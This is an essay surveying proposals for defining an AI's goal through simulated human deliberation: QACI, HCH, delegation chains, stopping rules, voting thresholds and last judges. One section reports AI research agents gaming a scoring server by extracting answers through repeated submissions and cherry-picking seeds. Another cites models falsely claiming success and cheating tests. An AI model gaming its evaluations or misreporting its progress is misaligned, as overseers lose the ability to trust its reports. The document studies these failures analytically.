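Leake's design has no budget. The copies could agree to write the remaining number of calls at the top of every note, but a confused copy might write a larger number than she received. To guarantee that the calls end, the evaluator has to keep the count itself and refuse any call that exceeds it. A copy who receives a budget of 1 then has to answer even if she isn't ready, and the designers need to decide what happens in that case. A budget limits only the calls, so it doesn't stop a program that runs forever on a copy's computer.

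Readers of *Humans Consulting HCH* suggested some looser rules. Each copy could ask only questions "smaller" than the one she received, or pass along the full list of questions above hers, so that somebody notices if question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. "Smaller" has a clear meaning in arithmetic. To multiply 351 by 5,019, a copy can ask for 300 × 5,019 and 51 × 5,019 and add the results. But it's not at all clear what would count as a smaller question than "what should the utility function be?"

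### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano first published HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", in January 2016. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another, without end. At the time, Christiano thought HCH was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems.

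Passing questions on could help Hugh prove a mathematical conjecture that he cannot prove alone. He sees that it would follow from three simpler statements, A, B and C, and puts each to the machine. The copy who receives A may break it into three simpler statements still. Eventually a copy receives one easy enough to prove directly, and the proofs are passed back up to Hugh. Different branches may prove the same simple statement thousands of times, which is wasteful but harmless in an idealised definition.

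Unlike Cindy, Hugh is still there when the reply arrives, because the definition freezes him while the copies work. He can then read an answer, change his mind and ask something else. HCH with no budget is the limit of Ought's f(x, n) as n goes to infinity, and the computation always ends when n is finite.

In weak HCH, the copies communicate only through questions and answers. This is a severe limit, because a person can't read a question containing a list of a million items in 15 minutes. Strong HCH also lets copies send one another further messages, and Ought combines this with pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of data. A copy can pass on a pointer to a book without opening the book, or open it one page at a time. She can also hold a pointer to another copy. When she sends that copy a message, she gets back a reply and a new pointer to the copy as it was after replying.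 She can later return to either version and ask something different.

This makes a large difference in theory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* considers AI systems that learn to imitate these arrangements. With weak HCH, they can in principle solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. With strong HCH, they can solve any problem that a program can decide, however long it takes. Roughly, this is because requiring every question to be short limits the number of different questions, and although that number is exponentially large, a computer could list all the answers. With pointers, a short question can refer to any amount of data, so the limit disappears. QACI goes further still in theory, because a copy can ask whether a program halts, which no program can always decide.

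These results show what an ideal arrangement could solve with an ideal strategy, but people disagree about what real humans would manage. One reader of Christiano's post asked about a version with 10 levels, where each person has one day and can ask 10 questions of the level below. That is 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that, if the people also had pointers, this version could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus.

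The weak point raised in the reply is how little time each person has. Three million years is far more than physicists needed, but each physicist could spend years learning the subject. In HCH each person has at most a day, so nobody can understand an idea that takes a week to learn, and the idea can exist only in the way the people are organised. QACI has the same difficulty if a session lasts a day or a week.

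Christiano also defined versions that could be built. In one, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a human would say after consulting P's own predictions. As Christiano stressed, this is quite different from asking P to predict HCH itself, and will usually predict less well, but it is easier to build. QACI's outer AI has the harder task of predicting the ideal process, with all its copies and oracles, instead of learning it one layer at a time.

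### The delegation chain of 2021

Christiano returned to the subject in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which he founded. The report is about getting an AI to tell people what it knows, even when they cannot check it themselves. The appendix discusses whether such an AI's answers would be enough to define a utility function.

In this version, one person chooses who should judge next. They may choose themselves after another day of thought, or somebody else they trust more. The person they choose does the same, and so on. The last person in this chain, sometimes written H_limit, makes the judgement that counts. If everybody passed the question on, nobody would ever judge, so the chain needs an end just as QACI does.

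The chain is meant to address both of Christiano's worries about the 2012 form, that it was too abstract for an AI to reason about and that it put people in circumstances too strange for good judgement. The AI only has to make easy predictions about humans and predictions about the future that an AI would need to make anyway if it sought power. The people in the chain live in the real world, and their AI defends them while they think. They can still hand the decision to a simulation.

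Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were part of a definition. Each would describe the future they wanted for themselves, much as they might when instructing an AI. Cindy, by contrast, always knows she is hypothetical.

| | QACI | HCH | 2021 chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers next | The same person, restarted | A copy of the same person | Anyone the current judge chooses |
| What the caller does next | Nothing, because the session is over | Reads the reply and continues | Nothing, having handed over the decision |
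| Where the person is | In an altered past | In an imagined arrangement | In a possible future |

A critic raised two problems. First, the chain may lead to a person in a very improbable future, and an AI may be bad at predicting such futures because it does not need to predict them to gain power. Second, H_limit will be thinking about their own life, so to get their opinion about what somebody long ago should have done, the designers might have to copy H_limit into a virtual room and explain the situation. That would bring back the hypothetical people that the new version was supposed to avoid.

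Christiano replied that the people in the chain should be very similar to those who will actually exist, and that nobody would have to judge the past. If the AI in some possible future cannot give people what they want, perhaps because it gathered too few resources early on, that future rates poorly under the definition, so the AI chooses a different course now. The people in that future need not know this is happening.

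Christiano doubted that the strongest form of this could work. People may grow wiser and realise that something in their past was bad, but keep quiet because reporting it would prevent their own world from existing. They might also look for signs that a possible future is theirs and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then have less reason to gather resources on their behalf. Christiano had no clear answer, but thought that many other ways of defining values had a worse version of the same problem. It is a drawback of using people who have lives of their own. Cindy has less to protect, since her session ends within days whatever she answers.

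### Is QACI a variant of HCH?

An early critic of QACI called it a minor variation on HCH with largely the same problems. Another asked why Leake did not use strong HCH or some other existing way of combining many copies.

Leake did not claim that the recursion was new, and replied to the second critic that it's unclear how anybody should design such a scheme in advance. QACI needs only the idea that a person can send a message to their own past self at one fixed moment. Leake thought that somebody could have explained this before the industrial revolution, given some magic to carry the messages, because no AI is involved. If the copies need a better way of organising themselves, they can take as long as they like to design it inside the computation.

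In the discussion of the first criticism, Leake stressed that the question and answer serve as an address for the person. Another participant stressed that the person is in the past, beyond the AI's influence.

The critic is mostly right about the call graph. If Hugh asks two questions and combines the replies, Cindy can do the same with the three-part expression above, using one extra session. She could even return a program that runs the whole of HCH with a budget of a billion. So any doubt about whether people can divide hard questions into small ones applies equally to QACI. The replies to the critic concern other parts of the design: how the AI identifies the person, why it cannot tamper with the answers, and who chooses the shape of the graph. Because that last choice is left to the copies, the first Cindy has only one session in which to choose how to organise everything that follows,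 or whom to trust with the choice.

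## When the process stops and what counts as its output

A copy who can always pass the question on never has to finish. The designers therefore need a rule that tells the outer AI which answer is final, and the proposals contain three kinds:

- Fixed length: the program runs for a number of steps that the designers chose in advance, and its state at that moment is the result.
- Stop signal: the program runs until a researcher sends an agreed mark, and whatever follows the mark is the result.
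- No stop: the AI values the running of the program itself, so there is no result to wait for.

A program that runs for a fixed number of steps always ends, and the designers can make that number as large as they like. But the steps may run out before the researchers finish, and a utility function missing its last line is useless. A commenter on Christiano's 2012 design suggested that after N steps, the AI should hand control to the simulated research project itself rather than to a document the project had written. The researchers could still be arguing at step N, because they would continue afterwards with the AI's power behind them. Christiano had started from a similar idea but thought that handing control to a program was hard to define, and the commenter had no method for it either.

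In the first version of QACI, the copies work until one of them sends a file that begins "okay AI, i'm done. the answer is:" and continues in formal mathematics. The copies can discuss this phrase in their notes as long as no note begins with it. A file of random bytes would start with these 33 characters about once in 3 × 10^79 tries, so noise will not end the process. A false stop would have to come from a copy who sends the phrase deliberately, or from inherited software that writes it at the wrong time. The fuller version needs no phrase because answers are mathematical expressions, and a copy ends the process by returning one that contains no further call.

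Leake's insulated goal-program never has to stop. The people inside can revise their conclusions for as long as the AI has energy to run them, without ever declaring them final. One commenter suggested leaving out the search for an answer and putting a good world inside the program, provided that nobody in it could build an unaligned AI that took over that world. In both versions the AI turns everything outside the program into hardware, a drawback Leake accepted.

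### A computer that hangs

In Christiano's 2012 design, the simulated person ends the process by returning a number through a terminal. If the person starts a program that never finishes and the terminal waits for it, the person can never type again, so the number that was supposed to define the AI's goal doesn't exist. Christiano thought this accident could be catastrophic, and that designers could make it unlikely but could not rule it out.

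One reader asked why the person couldn't just kill the frozen program and start again, as people do on ordinary computers. Christiano answered that people kill a program because it has taken too long, not because they know it is in an endless loop. The simulated computer could do the same, for instance by stopping any command after a million years. This would keep the computer from hanging, but it would also stop useful programs that need longer, and Christiano wanted the person to eventually be able to run programs of any length. That might matter because the design itself defines the simulated brain through a brute-force search for a model that explains brain-imaging data from the person, and such a search would take far longer than a million years.

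A complete safety net would have to distinguish slow programs from programs that never stop. This is the halting problem, and Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case.

Another commenter proposed keeping the step limit but giving the simulated computer an oracle for halting questions, like the one that QACI's copies have, with each answer counting as one step. The person could then learn the result of almost any long computation without running it. If a program would take a trillion years to produce a file, the person could write a second program that simulates the first and then stops only if the first bit of the file is 1. The person could learn that bit by asking the oracle one question, and could recover a gigabyte with about eight billion questions.

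The step limit is still necessary because the oracle can answer only for programs that don't call the oracle. If it also covered programs that do, the person could write one that queries the oracle about its own behavior and then does the opposite of the answer. The commenter admitted that an oracle would make the person's conclusions harder for the outer AI to predict, but thought the added difficulty was small compared with the difficulty already in the design.

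A limit on each command doesn't limit the whole process, since the person can keep typing new commands forever. The designers could name a default, such as zero, for the case where no number ever arrives. The expected score of an action would then be

P(the process ends) × (expected number if it ends) + P(it never ends) × 0

If the AI's actions cannot change whether the process ends, P is the same for every action, and the AI would rank its actions as if the process were sure to end. But if the AI became certain that the terminal had hung, it would score every action at zero and have no reason to prefer a good one.

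In QACI, the session ends on schedule, so a copy whose computer hangs loses at most a day or a week. A hung computer could do more harm in the insulated goal-program, because the AI's goal is to run the program unaltered. If the program fell into an empty loop, the AI would run the loop and count that as success.

### What the researchers hand over

The form of the output determines what the researchers have to settle before they can stop.

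| Output | Where it appears | What the researchers have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A single number | Christiano's 2012 design | How well the outer AI behaves |
| A utility function | The simpler versions of QACI | How good each possible outcome is |
| A score for each action | The formal version of QACI | How good each possible first move is |
| A program that takes control | The comment on the 2012 design | Who should decide from then on |

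A single number evaluates the AI, so before returning one, the researchers need to know what the AI does, or at least write a program that works this out. One critic doubted that a sealed program could contain a good enough description of the world for this, and thought that the AI's own observations had to be part of any goal. The critic also argued that the AI's actions should affect the value it is trying to raise, but not the researchers who define that value. Researchers who return a utility function can finish the definition without thinking about this particular AI, but if they return a number, they have to be much more careful to keep these two kinds of influence separate.

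The formal version of QACI is meant for an AI that takes one action and then halts. Leake's example of an action is a single command typed into a computer, which would probably build and start a better AI. The researchers' answer gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the AI looks for the action a with the highest value of

Score(a) = Σ P(h) × M(h) × G(a, h)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h about which world the AI is in. P(h) is how probable h is at the outset, M(h) is how well h matches this world, and G(a, h) is the score that the researchers' answer gives to command a if h is true. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and P × M is 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other. A cautious command that scores 0.6 under both gets a total of 0.60. A bolder command that scores 0.8 under the likelier hypothesis and 0.1 under the other gets a total of 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59,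 so the AI picks the cautious one.

Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function instead of a single action, but could not see how it would help or make the answer easier for the AI to guess. A commenter argued that an AI limited to a single action probably has to be far more intelligent than any human before it is useful at all, and that it would be safer to start with a weak system and increase its power gradually.

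The evaluator checks only the form of an answer, so a useless answer can pass. For example, "Every action scores 0.5" is valid, but it would leave the AI with no preference between saving the world and doing nothing.

Handing control to a program avoids the question of what form human goals take. When the process stops then matters less, because the researchers can still change their minds afterwards, but who is in charge inside the program at that moment matters much more.

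### The cost of stopping too soon

In QACI the first stop signal wins. If the work is done and a copy fails to notice, the next copy can notice instead. If a copy wrongly announces that the work is done, there is no next copy. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this asymmetry matters:

- The work needs N sessions, and no copy can give a correct answer before then.
- Every session has a chance h of sending a false stop signal.
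- Once the work is done, every session also has a chance g of sending a true one, and the answer that follows a true signal is always correct.
- These chances are independent from one session to the next, and nothing else goes wrong.

The process first has to get through N sessions without a false signal, which has probability (1 − h)^N. After that, true and false signals race each other, and the true one arrives first with probability g/(g + h). So

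P(correct output) ≈ (1 − h)^N × g/(g + h)

Take 10,000 sessions, which at a week each is 192 years of work, and let g be 0.1. The result then depends almost entirely on h:

| Chance of a false stop per session | Chance of a correct output |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

Even if a person is extraordinarily careful and wrongly declares the work finished only once in 10,000 weeks, the process still fails almost two times in three. Slow recognition does much less harm. If g falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the copies need about 100 extra sessions instead of 10 to notice that they have finished, but the chance of a correct output falls only from 0.37 to 0.36.

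The assumptions don't all err in the same direction. The designers will not know h, which makes the average outcome better than the table suggests. If h is equally likely to be 1 in 5,000 or 0, its average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a correct output is about 0.57. On the other hand, the sessions are not independent. A handover note that says the answer is nearly ready makes every later copy more likely to stop, even if the note is wrong. Requiring other copies to confirm a stop signal would help, as long as they don't share the mistake.

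If the process has a fixed length, no copy can end the work early, so the designers have to guess how long it will take. They can guess high, since a longer run is no harder to specify, but the researchers' values then have more time to drift after the useful work is over.

### Knowing when the work is finished

The calculation assumes that its work will at some point be finished. A critic of the insulated goal-program doubted this, arguing that reflection on values has no natural end and that humanity may not have goals that fit into a utility function, even after unlimited thought. The critic expected an endless series of better approximations, each reliable over a wider range of situations than the last. The right outer AI for such a series would be a mild optimizer, one that acts only where its current approximation can be trusted. If this is correct, any claim to have the final answer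 is false. The most useful output would be an approximation together with the range of situations where it is reliable, but an AI that maximizes a score would not use that information.

A related objection comes from moral philosophy. Some philosophers define what is good for a person as whatever an idealised version of that person would want. One critic replies that people can choose how much authority to give various idealised selves, but that no such self has a privileged claim to be right. At some point a person has to decide who to become instead of trying to discover it. If so, finishing would be partly a decision for the simulated researchers, because further study could not tell them when to stop.

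Participants in a discussion of indirect normativity considered whether the researchers need to recognise the end at all. One objected that assuming people's preferences have already settled avoids the difficulty. The reply was to let deliberation run long enough that the designers expect preferences to have settled well enough. This is an argument for a fixed length of time. It moves the judgement from the researchers to the designers, who have thought about the problem for less time but are not caught up in the process.

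*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes the criteria for convergence as self-referential also in reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, and in some of Christiano's designs. Researchers in a sealed computation use their own values to decide whether those values have settled. If a bad idea has become dominant among them, the people who would have to notice the problem already accept the idea.

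Researchers with an unlimited computer could better test their draft goal by giving it to a simulated AI in a simulated world and looking at what happens. This would expose many errors that no amount of argument would find, such as a goal that the AI satisfies in an absurd way. However, one commenter pointed out that a decent person would refuse to create worlds full of suffering, even inside a hypothetical computer, and a draft goal that fails badly might create one. The researchers would also still have to judge whether the outcome is good, since the test shows only what would happen.

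### Nine researchers with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a research team that could always find out how well it was doing. The team consisted of nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel. Their problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Each copy had its own workspace, a shared forum, a place to store code and access to a server that scored its results:

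score = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (best possible result − weak model's result)

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it matches this best possible result.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat examples and reached a score of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 in another five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They did best when each started from a different, vaguely worded suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

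A score of 0.97 meant the problem was nearly solved by the only measure the copies had. On new problems, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic suggested this trial may have been too simple, since it covered only one idea. Even so, a team that stopped at 0.97 would have had a method that worked mainly on the models and data used to develop it.

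The copies also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher altogether.
- In coding, where the task was to predict whether a program was correct, copies wrote tests and ran the program.
- Some trained the model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it.
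- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and the higher score showed which answer was right.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the copies found others. The copies could submit as often as they liked, and only a very strict limit, about ten submissions in hundreds of hours, would have helped. Anthropic was able to detect and disqualify the entries produced by cheating because people outside the experiment could read the code and run new tests, which nobody can do for a sealed computation.

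Later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a stricter arrangement in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents tried to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. As in QACI, every round of work was a fresh session, and a file of notes carried the results forward. An agent stopped after 48 hours or when its scores levelled off.

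Chen and colleagues took several precautions against false success. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, because the overall score fell to zero if they failed to improve on any one of them. They also had to describe each method before seeing its results, and could not edit the description later. A further test stayed hidden from them. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. When agents worked on only one visible test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

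Simulated researchers could copy most of this. They could use a clock, freeze their predictions in the notes and judge every proposal in several ways. But they could not have a hidden test of whether their conclusions about value are correct, because whoever wrote the test would need to know the correct conclusions already.

### Research with no reliable check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute explain why success on problems with a score may be little evidence of success in the rest of alignment research. They call a task crisp if experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if the standard is unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement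 is systematically wrong, because more reviewers of the same kind will approve the same mistakes.

They are concerned about a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable AI is safe. They set aside the possibility of deliberate sabotage. Even honest agents would face at least two tasks of the dangerous kind. The agents cannot measure directly whether a very capable AI would cause harm, so they have to interpret substitutes, such as tests of honesty. They also have to combine pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions. Ten papers may each suggest that an AI is safe, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they are much less reassuring than ten independent papers.

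Science usually recovers from errors of this sort. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on such corrections, because the decisive experiment may be to deploy the AI, and a wrong answer could then be catastrophic. A stop signal in a sealed computation has the same problem more acutely, because the researchers can find out whether their answer was right only by releasing it, and by then their work is over.

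They also cite figures that show how readily AI systems claim success. On coding tasks that were deliberately made impossible, GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. If each session had a 29 percent chance of producing a false stop signal, a chain would survive its first ten sessions only about 3 percent of the time. A conscientious person would surely do better than these systems, but a copy who has one week to work on a question that needs centuries also faces a task they can't complete in the time available.

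Only part of the argument applies to simulated people. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that are especially hard to spot, partly because training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, and partly because the agents make errors no human would make. Copies of a real person have had no such training, and their errors are human ones that other people might recognise. But the worry about shared mistakes applies at least as strongly to them, because the copies in QACI have the same memories, temperament and blind spots, where AI agents may have the same training data, and the copies often have only one another as reviewers.

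Some of the paper's remedies for AI agents could also help the copies. One is to practise on research problems with known answers. The designers could put such problems in the first file with the solutions encrypted, and have later copies record how often someone wrongly announced that they had a correct answer. This would give a rough estimate of h for problems of that kind. A copy who learned that one in 50 of these announcements is wrong would have a strong reason to wait.

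Another suggestion is to condense a large body of research into a few new results, and to score them by how well a separate agent can use them to predict the conclusions of the full research. Simulated researchers could test their handover notes this way, by giving one copy only the notes and comparing its predictions with the archive. A good score would show that the notes are faithful to the archive, including any mistakes in it.

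## Votes, vetoes and supervising stages

If other copies have to confirm a stop signal, the process ends with a vote. Somebody then has to decide who votes, how many votes are enough and what happens to a rejected draft. The proposals cover very little of this.

Leake's most direct suggestion is in a list of plans for the insulated goal-program. Simulated researchers, or neural networks that roughly represent human values, do the main work while others watch from a level above and can abort or change the plan. Leake doesn't specify who appoints these supervisors, what they should count as a failure or what happens after they abort. The list does include some tools they could use, such as observer programs, which take a slice of a simulated world for somebody to examine and perhaps edit.

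The power to abort is much weaker than the power to change plans, which lets a supervisor write the result. A supervisor who can only abort may still waste good work. Supervisors may also need supervising, a problem encountered by the philosopher who argued that people choose how much authority to give their idealised selves. Suppose ten copies may take no step of reasoning until another ten have thought about it for a thousand years and endorsed it. One could equally require a hundred copies, or another layer to check the checkers. With ten checkers for every person in the layer below, one researcher needs 1,110 checkers over three layers, and there is no obvious reason to stop at three.

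Leake's ideas for extending QACI mostly add people. The designers could record many sessions with the same person and choose among them at random, to get a wider range of that person's views. They could also involve several people and let them talk to one another during a session, perhaps by video. In the real session, the command for starting a call would do nothing. In another version, a copy asks for fifty chains of sessions, each starting from a different thought, and for one more chain to read all fifty results and decide the answer. Unlike members of a committee, the first fifty chains have no power over the answer, because the last chain can ignore them.

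### The power of the first session

QACI's evaluator doesn't count votes, so a vote takes place only if a copy writes one into her answer. Cindy could return an expression like this:

V = Eval_utility(QACI("Write the best utility function you can."))

n = the number of "yes" answers when ten more copies read V and decide whether to release it

result = V if n ≥ 8, and otherwise Eval_utility(QACI("V failed. The objections were: …"))

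The evaluator applies this rule mechanically, so no later copy can release V with only seven approvals. But the example contains a serious mistake, because if V fails, the question goes to a single copy, whose answer becomes the result without a vote. To fix this, Cindy has to apply the same test to every later draft.

Nobody has to approve Cindy's rule. In her week-long session, she alone chooses the threshold, the number of voters, the wording of the question and what the voters read before they answer. She could also return a utility function of her own without holding a vote.

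*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a similar problem for the programmers of an AI that acts on humanity's idealised wishes. They have to choose a starting definition, and different reasonable definitions might settle into different end points, each the best by its own standard. As Yudkowsky put it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He proposed starting with a rule that can replace itself. For example, people who decide things together can later agree to let everybody decide separately, but people who start out separately have no shared process for changing how they interact.

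If simulated researchers follow this advice and make their rules easy to amend, they have to decide who can amend them. If a simple majority can, any protection for a minority lasts only as long as the majority wants it. Yudkowsky accepted that 80 percent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. If an amendment needs unanimity, one person can keep an early mistake in place forever. The researchers can't use the best voting rule to choose their voting rule, because they would already have to know which one is best. They may still all agree to reject some plainly disastrous rules.

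### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

A group of checkers can mistakenly release a bad output or block a good one. Requiring more approvals makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

Suppose ten checkers work independently. Each one misses a bad output 30 percent of the time and wrongly rejects a good one 20 percent of the time. If all ten have to approve, the chances are

P(bad output released) = 0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

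P(good output blocked) = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Unanimity therefore releases about 6 in a million bad outputs but blocks 89 percent of good ones. For a lower threshold of k approvals, the chance of releasing a bad output is the sum of C(10, j) × 0.3^j × 0.7^(10−j) for j from k to 10, where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j checkers from ten. A similar sum gives the chance of blocking a good output.

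| Approvals needed | Bad output released | Good output blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (a majority) | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 0.16% | 32% |
| 9 | 0.014% | 62% |
| 10 (unanimity) | 0.0006% | 89% |

Requiring a majority of ten checkers to approve an output releases far fewer bad outputs and blocks far fewer good ones than relying on a single checker. Each approval required beyond a majority blocks more good outputs per bad release prevented than the one before it. Raising the requirement from nine approvals to ten prevents about 14 bad releases in 100,000, but blocks another 27 good outputs in every 100.

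The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Assume good and bad drafts are equally common and each draft is voted on only once. If releasing a bad output is 100 times as harmful as blocking a good one, the group should require eight approvals. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, nine is best, and unanimity is best only from about 1,950 times. Many people who worry about AI would say the true ratio is far higher, because the harm from a bad output might be irreversible. But blocking a good output can also cause irreversible harm, if the AI then does nothing and somebody else builds a worse one.

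These figures depend heavily on the checkers making their mistakes independently, which copies of one person will not do.

### What happens after a veto

A blocked draft might lead to another round, to a default that the designers chose beforehand or to no output at all.

Requiring a unanimous vote often blocks good drafts, but this hardly matters inside a sealed computation, where taking time for another round has almost no downside. Suppose every round produces a new draft, half of all drafts are good, and ten new independent checkers vote each time. Unanimity then takes about 19 rounds on average and releases a bad output only once in 18,000 cases. Majority rule takes two rounds on average and releases a bad output once in 21 cases.

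If the work is so hard that only one draft in 1,000 is good, majority rule releases a draft after about 21 rounds, and that draft is bad 98 percent of the time. Unanimity takes about 8,800 rounds, and 5 percent of the released drafts are still bad. If the researchers can't produce a good draft at all, ten checkers who must all agree will still eventually approve a bad one. At one round a week, the chance that they have done so reaches one half after about 2,250 years.

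Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, where Yudkowsky returned to the proposal in 2016, also warns that if a project needs a dozen tries at its definition, the version that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden. Simulated researchers could count failed drafts and treat a high number as evidence against the next one that passes.

A default is safe only if the AI does something harmless with it. For example, if the default gives every action the same score, the designers also have to add a rule for ties, such as shutting down. An orderly shutdown also lets people outside try again. If there is no output, the definition gives the AI no goal, and what the AI does depends on how it was built.

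Arbital describes a longer sequence of fallbacks. It responds to the worry that most people, even after unlimited reflection, might be happy to own artificial people as slaves. The proposed AI would do the following:

1. Work out what everybody on Earth would want after idealised reflection.
2. Work out what the contributors to the project would want after the same reflection, and let them vote only yes or no on the first result.
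3. If they vote no, work out everybody's wishes again, leaving out the parts of people's thinking that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
4. Put this second result to the same vote.
5. If it fails too, shut down safely so that people can think again.

The contributors can block a result but can't edit it. According to Arbital, the AI should remove any thought they have that the fallback might suit them better, so that they vote against the first result only if it is too horrible to allow. The AI should also remove everybody else's worries about the vote, because otherwise the vote would influence the result before anyone cast it.

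QACI cannot remove one particular kind of thought from a person. The nearest substitute is to show voters a draft without telling them what will happen if they reject it. This might work for a fresh copy in her first hour, but she knows how the scheme works and could guess what would happen. Any rule that offers a second option gives some voters a reason to reject an acceptable first option.

### The last judge

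Yudkowsky also considered giving the final check to a single person. In 2004 he worried that coherent extrapolated volition might work exactly as designed and still hurt people. The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, somebody tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it and return one bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop.

Arbital uses an example from ancient Greece to explain why the answer is so narrow. Suppose the Greeks had built an AI to carry out humanity's idealised wishes. If they looked at the result first, they might be horrified that it contained no glorious deaths in battle, and change it. If they refused on principle to look, a programming error might turn their world into paperclips. A judge who can only stop the AI would protect them against the error without letting them rewrite the future. To make sure nothing else gets out, Arbital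 suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. Looking may also be dangerous, because a simulated future could contain things that damage a viewer's mind.

"Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," Yudkowsky wrote. But programmers who can use an off switch often enough can crudely steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries. Choosing among three results gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen gives them four.

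The judge's task would be extremely hard. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American from 1800 who saw the United States in 2000 would find much of it shocking, including some of its moral progress. A good future will therefore contain something that horrifies people today, and the judge must distinguish that from a real disaster. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the idealised wishes of humanity let infants develop in whatever way suits their own minds, so they might not become human. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads the wise philosophical justification and has to decide whether to shut the AI down.

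In QACI nobody runs the computation to the end, so a living judge could inspect only the AI's guesses about the result. The judge therefore has to be one of the simulated researchers. Every fresh copy also comes from the past in Yudkowsky's sense, because she starts on the same morning as the first copy. If she starts after earlier copies have done 1,000 years of work, she is at least as far from their latest conclusions as the American from 1800 was from the year 2000. This protects against slow drift, because she hasn't drifted, but it also makes her likely to reject a good answer that she can't understand in a week. A sensible compromise would be to let her ask for a better explanation several times before she votes, though persistent explainers might wear her down.

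In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Thomas Cederborg examines a judge that is an idealised version of a living person, whom he calls Steve. Suppose the programmers have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, so the idealisation procedure starts from something slightly different from Steve. The resulting mind understands everything, including this mistake. Because it knows that its origin was not quite human, it is unwilling to interfere with a decision that humans made, and it approves a plan that would have appalled Steve. Neither the real Steve, who doesn't understand the problem, nor the AI, whose goal is the plan, objects.

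The details are far-fetched, but the general point is good. The more a procedure improves a judge's understanding, the less certain anyone can be that the judge will still react as Steve would. A fresh copy reacts exactly as the original person would, but she may not understand what she is judging.

Cederborg also describes more ordinary failures. Someone might build the off switch badly, or people who feel sure of their answer might remove it. Even a careful team could decide that the judge is faulty and go ahead without it if the judge keeps stopping the AI while a rival is about to launch something much worse. Cederborg isn't arguing against last judges, and compares them to seat belts, which are useful unless the driver thinks they protect against everything.

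Another early reply, *SIAI CV critique*, preferred a continuing exchange between the AI and humanity to a "final" collective wish worked out in advance. People could then correct a mistake that one judge had missed. But the exchange would break the seal, which protects against an AI that manipulates the people it has to satisfy.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

When voters want different things, they can bargain as well as vote. In 2009 Bostrom suggested an imaginary parliament for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates make deals and vote. Newberry and Ord developed a version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) that uses proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning.

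Arbital suggested using the parliament for coherent extrapolated volition, with delegates who represent people instead of theories. Delegates must bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, although none takes place. This stops 51 percent of them from ignoring the rest. It also lets a minority use its influence on whatever it cares about most. For instance, a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them if most others only weakly preferred otherwise.

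The imaginary lottery gives every delegate a fallback. A delegate who refuses every deal still has some chance of getting exactly what they want, so the others have to offer something better than that chance. This is close to bargaining under unanimity, except that one delegate chosen at random decides if they fail to agree.

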